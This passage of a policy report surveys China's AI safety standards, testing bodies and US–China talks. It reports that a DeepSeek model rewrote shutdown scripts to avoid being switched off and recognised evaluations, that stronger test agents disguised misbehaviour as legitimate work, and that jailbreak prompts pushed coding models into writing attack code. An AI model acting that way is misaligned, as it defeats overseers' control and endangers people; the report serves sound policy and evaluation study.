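The design of the rules also makes them better suited to controlling content than to addressing severe risks. Chinese legal and industry experts, including employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, explained in *Science* in 2025 that the rules focus on providers of AI services and exempt research and the open-sourcing of models. A regulator can correct a public chatbot that gives forbidden answers but has much less control over a dangerous model once anyone can download it. The experts recommended "a more cautious approach" to frontier models.

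Geopolitechs interprets the yearly Framework as preserving the CAC's influence while avoiding new binding law. That would explain why severe risks are easier to put in a Framework than in a standard, since companies don't have to act on its warnings and officials have nothing to enforce. Even so, Geopolitechs considered version 1.0 useful, mainly because it laid the groundwork for more detailed rules and regulations.

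### Other bodies and other rules

Chinese authorities could also act on severe risks without TC260. CAICT, which belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), has already gone further in its plans for testing. In February 2026 it released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, which added tests for self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its earlier tests of content, resistance to attack and applications. AI Safety in China notes that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of this range. The first results were for agents that run on a user's own device. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse malicious tasks.

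CAICT has published detailed results on whether AI models help with cyberattacks. In 2025 it tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu). People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without modification. When testers used more advanced prompts to get round the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time. CAICT rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, had earlier concluded that CAICT's testing had narrowed and focused largely on hallucinations. He withdrew that judgement in the newsletter's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* because he had overlooked the tests on coding models.

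A second institute under MIIT began recruiting partners for another benchmark in July 2026. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that it will measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. None of these is specific to severe risks. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in GB/T 45654-2025, so the institute has probably adopted TC260's list. If so, TC260 influences testing even at a rival ministry, but the ministry's benchmark also omits the risks that TC260 left out.

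Regulators can write a binding rule themselves when they want one quickly. The CAC and its partner agencies took four months to turn the draft regulation on AI companions into a final text, while the generative AI standard took eleven months from public draft to publication. The regulation has applied since 15 July 2026 to services that offer continuous emotional interaction. It bans virtual partners and family members for minors and requires parental consent for users under 14. After consultation, the agencies softened a requirement that a person take over the conversation in an emergency such as suicidal thoughts. The final text instead calls for "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact.

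On 2 April 2026 MIIT and nine other institutions issued binding measures on ethics review. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review AI projects before they go ahead, and certain high-risk projects need an additional expert review. These measures apply at the research stage, which the generative AI rules do not cover. CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute plan to write the supporting standards, so the technical detail for these measures is set to come from outside TC260.

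Legal scholars have proposed going much further:

- A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants developers to monitor and assess foundation models for "extreme safety risks", including loss of control, throughout a model's life. Zhou Hui, a leading member of the group, has separately argued that the State Council, China's central government, should have the power to suspend dangerous development.
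- A group at the China University of Political Science and Law wants a legal framework with safety standards for frontier technology, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks.
- A 13-page draft "basic law" from Nanjing University would ban uses such as terrorism and leave most details to later regulations.

None of these proposals has legal force, and the prospects for a general AI law are uncertain. The State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 mentioned a draft AI law, but its 2025 plan referred only to "advancing legislative work". In April 2026, two articles in state media argued against a unified law, one on the grounds that conditions were "not ripe".

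Competition between these bodies weakens the case for TC260 less than it appears to. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have many of the skills needed to test for severe risks, but Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand access to companies' models before release or that its findings automatically affect approval. TC260, by contrast, is already connected to the CAC's filing process. CAICT and the laboratory are also represented in WG9's leadership, so their tests could become TC260 standards. A new law would probably need technical standards too, though it could assign another body to write them.

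### Whether developers behave differently

Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks leading Chinese and foreign models through benchmark tests, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour) and data analysis. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, a summary of early results from 2025, reports a Risk Index for each of four fields. Over one year, the highest index any model had reached rose 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Indices for the GPT and Claude families stayed low throughout. Those for the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families spiked early and then declined.

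In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched version 2.0 of the platform in July, so changes in the tests may account for part of the increase.

These results cannot show what effect Chinese standards had. GB/T 45654-2025 took effect in November 2025, a few months before the improvement in misuse safeguards, but it doesn't require tests for the misuse that Concordia measures. The safeguards may have improved because of foreign customers, criticism from researchers or better training methods. A risk index can also rise while safeguards improve, because models become more capable. To isolate a standard's effect, researchers would need a standard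 that requires a test for a severe risk. They would then need to compare how the models it covers and similar models it doesn't cover changed after it took effect.

Some individual companies show signs of change. In September and October 2026, Concordia AI reported a staged release of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 model, a new safety department at ByteDance and curbs on cyber offence in Moonshot's Kimi. TC260's standards are only one possible reason for these steps.

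DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of severe risks and, according to the resulting report, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), agreed the fee in advance and had no say over the findings. The assessment found the model substantially safer than its predecessor and less capable of dangerous tasks than the leading models. But to avoid being switched off, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant tests without additional guardrails, and in 12% with them. This matters especially for DeepSeek because people who download an open-weight model can run it without guardrails. Attacks meant to bypass the model's safeguards lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. The model often recognised that it was being evaluated, including in the shutdown tests, so these results may not match its behaviour in ordinary use.

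Few Chinese developers publish anything comparable. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which covered 857 models released by nine leading companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of these models, and only nine of those had results available by launch. The companies may have tested many of the others privately. Filing requires a safety assessment, but the report goes to the CAC, so low publication rates are a poor measure of how much testing Chinese standards have produced.

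## What this means for people who want to engage with China

Published advice on dealing with TC260 is scarce. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, by Oliver Guest and Karson Elmgren, gives the most direct advice, but it is written for the American and British AI safety institutes. Analysts, technical researchers and companies mostly have to infer their options from how the committee works.

### Reading a TC260 document

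The first thing to check about a TC260 document is its status, because a reader who mistakes the Framework for a standard, or a recommended standard for a mandatory one, will overstate what companies must do. National standards also list the organisations that drafted them, and a listed company that sells compliance testing may profit from the requirements.

Readers can often learn more by comparing a rule's draft with its final text than by reading either alone. AI Safety in China compared the two versions of two binding rules that regulators issued in April 2026. The draft regulation on AI companions covered all "human-like" AI, while the final version covers only continuous emotional interaction and exempts tutoring bots and productivity assistants. The ethics review measures became stricter. The draft required institutions to set up ethics committees only "where conditions permit", and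 the ministries deleted that phrase. A similar comparison shows that TC260 dropped severe risks from its generative AI standard.

To judge a standard's force, an analyst should check both whether regulations refer to it and whether it refers to regulations. Searching only the Interim Measures, for example, would miss their connection to TC260-003.

Other Chinese terms are as ambiguous as *anquan*. Guest and Elmgren caution that Chinese policymakers often seem to use "controllable" to mean national control over AI rather than the technical safety of a system. *Tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either general-purpose AI, which already exists, or artificial general intelligence. A testing laboratory managed by CAICT uses the second translation in its own English text.

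Each stage of drafting leaves a public trace:

| Public sign | What it shows | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Call for members or drafters | TC260 has chosen a topic | Apply, if eligible, or contact likely drafters |
| Meeting agenda | Titles under discussion | Send relevant research to participants |
| Draft for comment | Proposed requirements and thresholds | Comment before the deadline |
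| Final text | Which requirements survived | Compare it with the draft |
| Regulation or filing guidance that uses the standard | Whether companies can ignore it | Revise any forecast about its effect |

The call for drafters is probably the most useful of these signs, because the participants have not yet committed to a text. For the risk-grading standard, the call came ten months before the public draft.

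SESEC and Concordia's newsletter make TC260's work easier to follow in English. SESEC, the European standards project, has partners including the European Commission and the European Free Trade Association (SESEC, *China's AI Policies, Regulations and Standards as of 2025*, 2025). Its staff attend TC260 meetings, and its *Agenda of SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) lists the proposed and draft standards that each working group discussed. Its *TC260 AI Standardization* (2025) gives an overview of projects under way. Concordia's newsletter covers severe risks more closely and separates what a document contains from what Concordia thinks it implies.

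### What technical researchers can offer

A drafting group has to turn a concern into requirements that an assessor can check. It can therefore use a test procedure with a scoring rule, a pass mark and a known error rate much more easily than a paper arguing that AI deception is dangerous.

The choice of scoring rule can completely change a model's result. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes a test that CAICT ran in early 2024 on eight models, using 7,343 questions in 12 categories. The "Responsibility Score" was the share of questions that a model answered accurately and appropriately. The "Safety Score" also counted refusals as successes. A model that refused every question would score 100% for safety and zero for responsibility, so a standard that used only the Safety Score would reward useless models.

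The Shanghai AI Laboratory's testing platform, OpenCompass, already includes foreign benchmarks such as TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model's answers are true. The laboratory's own benchmark, SALAD-Bench, includes tests of whether a model helps with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs WG9, so a published method that the laboratory adopts could plausibly become part of a standard.

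Agents offer the clearest opening, since TC260 has proposed a standard on testing their security. AI Safety in China describes an existing Fudan University system, AutoControl Arena, that builds test environments for agents. Ordinary code runs the files, databases and tools, which must behave consistently, while a language model writes the dialogue. The Fudan team found that weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised their misbehaviour as legitimate work. A standard that counted only visible violations could therefore give the more dangerous agent a better score.

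Thresholds need similar work. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, have proposed sorting open-source models into three tiers by capability and by how widely they could spread, according to AI Safety in China. To apply the tiers, a regulator would need cut-offs between them and a way to measure both capability and potential spread.

TC260's 2025 emergency guide sets incident levels for data leaks and harmful content but not for loss of control. For incident reporting, researchers could propose definitions of loss-of-control incidents, including near misses, and a minimum set of logs for companies to keep. A Tianjin University system called AIR detects an agent's failures as they happen, guides the agent through containment and recovery, and writes a new rule to prevent a repeat. In its developers' tests, it succeeded more than 90% of the time at each stage measured.

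### Mutual recognition of evaluations

Zhou Bowen has called for exploring mutual recognition of evaluation results. Under this arrangement, a testing body in one country would accept results from a testing body in another, so a developer would not have to repeat the test. The two bodies would need to test the same version of a model with the same tools and settings, and score it the same way. Each would also need to trust that neither the developer nor the other government had influenced the outcome.

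TC260's current tests are poor candidates for mutual recognition because providers write their own questions, and Western institutes are unlikely to recognise a score for upholding "core socialist values". Tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, or lets a user shut it down, would be better candidates because Chinese and Western governments want the same result. Tests about biological weapons would be harder to share because a good set of questions can itself be sensitive. As a modest first step, a Chinese and a foreign laboratory could run the same public benchmark on the same open-weight model and explain any difference in their scores. Neither would need access to the other country's closed models.

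### Joining, commenting and approaching drafters

TC260 opened applications to join WG9 on 20 March 2026. Companies, universities, research institutes and other registered bodies could apply, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership* (2026). Applicants probably need to be registered in China, since SESEC reports that a different national committee set that condition for its working group on AI chips.

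WG9 has 89 member organisations, including several foreign-invested companies in China, according to SESEC's *Overview of TC260 First Standards Week 2026* (2026). China's Foreign Investment Law, in force since 2020, gives these companies the same right as domestic ones to take part in standard-setting. Foreign companies were taking part in TC260 before it began work on generative AI. After the committee grew from 48 to 81 members, Microsoft and Cisco confirmed that they were members, according to The Paypers' *China takes new move in drafting cybersecurity rules*. Most of the other members were Chinese officials and domestic technology companies. A multinational can therefore join through its Chinese subsidiary, but a foreign university or think tank without a legal entity in China probably cannot.

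Such an organisation can still comment on public drafts. Useful comments will probably identify a clause, propose replacement wording in Chinese and attach evidence. How much weight TC260 gives to foreign comments is uncertain.

Concordia AI became a member of WG9 in spring 2026. Membership lets it see the drafting and argue for tests of severe risks. It also gives Concordia a reason to stay on good terms with TC260, a body it analyses, and to regard TC260's work as important. Concordia also has ties to other organisations in this debate. It has worked with CAICT to collect examples of good practice in managing frontier risks, and in early 2026 it co-hosted a Munich workshop on AI crises with the Carnegie Endowment and others. Agreement between Carnegie and Concordia is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected groups, and analysts have good reason to check both against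 the Chinese texts.

Guest and Elmgren recommend approaching individuals who have worked directly on AI safety standards, because TC260 covers many other technologies. They advise the American and British institutes against choosing the CAC as a counterpart, because technical cooperation with a censorship office could contribute directly to human rights abuses. They also consider Peng Cheng Lab, a state research institute, less suitable because of its close links to the military.

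Guest and Elmgren acknowledge a drawback to this advice. If China ever blocked a model because it could copy itself or help to make biological weapons, the CAC would probably make that decision. TC260's drafters also work under the CAC's guidance, so talking to them instead of the CAC reduces the ethical problem but doesn't remove it.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) calls itself China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris AI Action Summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition that mainly represents China abroad and also advises the government. Its members include Tsinghua University, CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial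 Intelligence. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao.

CnAISDA did not appear to be set up to test models itself, though several of its members test them. A foreign institute could use CnAISDA for introductions and then discuss methods with the member that runs the tests. Singer and colleagues find CnAISDA's claim to government support credible but its exact relationship with the government unclear. They also list obstacles to American engagement, including hawkish attitudes in both countries and the US administration's preference for talking about AI's opportunities.

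### International standards

People who cannot join a Chinese committee can work through the international bodies ISO and IEC, usually via their national standards organisation. TC260 set up a study group on international cybersecurity standards at the same meetings where it set up WG9. Another Chinese committee, TC28/SC42, has worked on a national version of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Work on international standards can influence Chinese practice without direct contact with TC260, though a management standard is very different from a test for dangerous capabilities.

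European standards officials have their own reason to keep this route open. In *Cooperation and contestation*, Fuchs reports one official saying that they wanted the international system to stay attractive to China so that China would not build a separate one.

### The US–China AI dialogue

Official talks have moved quickly in 2026, but few details about testing are public. In May, American and Chinese delegations in Beijing discussed a protocol to keep non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). In September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that this followed a meeting in New York between US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice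 Premier He Lifeng.

At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit that week, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which differ mainly in terminology. The White House uses "SI", for "super intelligence", to name the dialogue and the channel, while the Chinese State Council uses "AI".

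On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Pre-release testing is the part of the dialogue closest to WG9's work. A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

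When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said one commitment was that no major military operation should start without human involvement, and the leaders were expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). An agreed definition of a reportable incident, or a named technical body on each side, would be better evidence of progress on testing than another summit statement.

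### The case against engagement

Safety research can also help censors, because a method that makes a model refuse requests for weapons more reliably can do the same for questions about Tiananmen. Researchers can limit this by working on tests for severe risks and avoiding keyword lists and political question banks. But they can't control how others use a general technique for making refusals harder to bypass.

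Cooperation could also strengthen a rival. Testing for cyber or biological risks requires expertise that is useful to attackers, and detailed feedback on a model's failures may help its developer improve it. Sharing published methods carries less of this risk because Chinese developers can read them anyway. Joint testing that uses unpublished questions or privileged access to a model is riskier and needs a stronger justification.

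Another worry is that the talks achieve nothing. Singer and colleagues found in 2025 that CnAISDA had yet to turn its international role into substantive domestic safety policy, and thought the government backed it largely to gain a place in global discussions. On the day he received Xi in September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Western proposals for testing may also meet suspicion while the United States is tightening its limits on chips. At the UN Security Council, Pakistan, a founding member of the China-led World AI Cooperation Organization, warned against safety measures becoming "instruments of denial of technology".

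Supporters of engagement reply that contact has value before it produces an agreement. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes this case for regular exchanges between the two governments. Singer and colleagues argue that CnAISDA shows how ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems without a treaty. TC260's record supports this only in part, because it has added severe risks to its Framework but not yet to its required tests.

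Commenting on a public draft or publishing a test has little downside, even if TC260 ignores it. Private technical cooperation is harder to justify unless the Chinese partner has a specific use for the work and can explain who else will see it.

### Legal limits

US export rules cover technology and software as well as goods. Under the Export Administration Regulations, published information and research intended for publication are generally exempt from the controls, which is another reason to prefer open methods. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports require special licensing. A 2022 rule lets Americans share certain less sensitive technology and software with listed organisations for standards work without a licence, but it doesn't cover cooperation more generally. An institution can also be added to the list after being recommended as a partner.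 Guest and Elmgren named the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as a promising partner in 2024, and the department listed it in March 2025.

The rules continue to change. AsiaOne reports that three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. A joint project that gives a Chinese partner computing power therefore needs a separate check against the current rules.

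China's Data Security Law of 2021 and related rules restrict the export of "important data", which can require a security assessment by the CAC. Test logs and incident reports could fall into this category. The law on overseas non-governmental organisations, in force since 2017, requires foreign foundations and think tanks to register an office or file a temporary activity with a Chinese partner before working in mainland China. The 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law extended its scope to documents and data related to national security, so interviews and requests for unpublished drafts carry risks for Chinese contacts as well as visitors. Anyone planning a project should have a lawyer check the current rules in China and their own country.

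### Skills and roles

Existing work draws on Chinese-language research, standards expertise, event organising and AI safety testing. Singer and colleagues based their study of CnAISDA on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents. SESEC employs a standards specialist in China who reports to European partners. In spring 2026 Concordia was adding seven people across research, events and AI safety testing, according to AI Safety in China.

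The ethics review measures may create new technical roles, since they allow institutions to outsource reviews to service centres. The planned supporting standards are meant to cover the technical skills reviewers must have.
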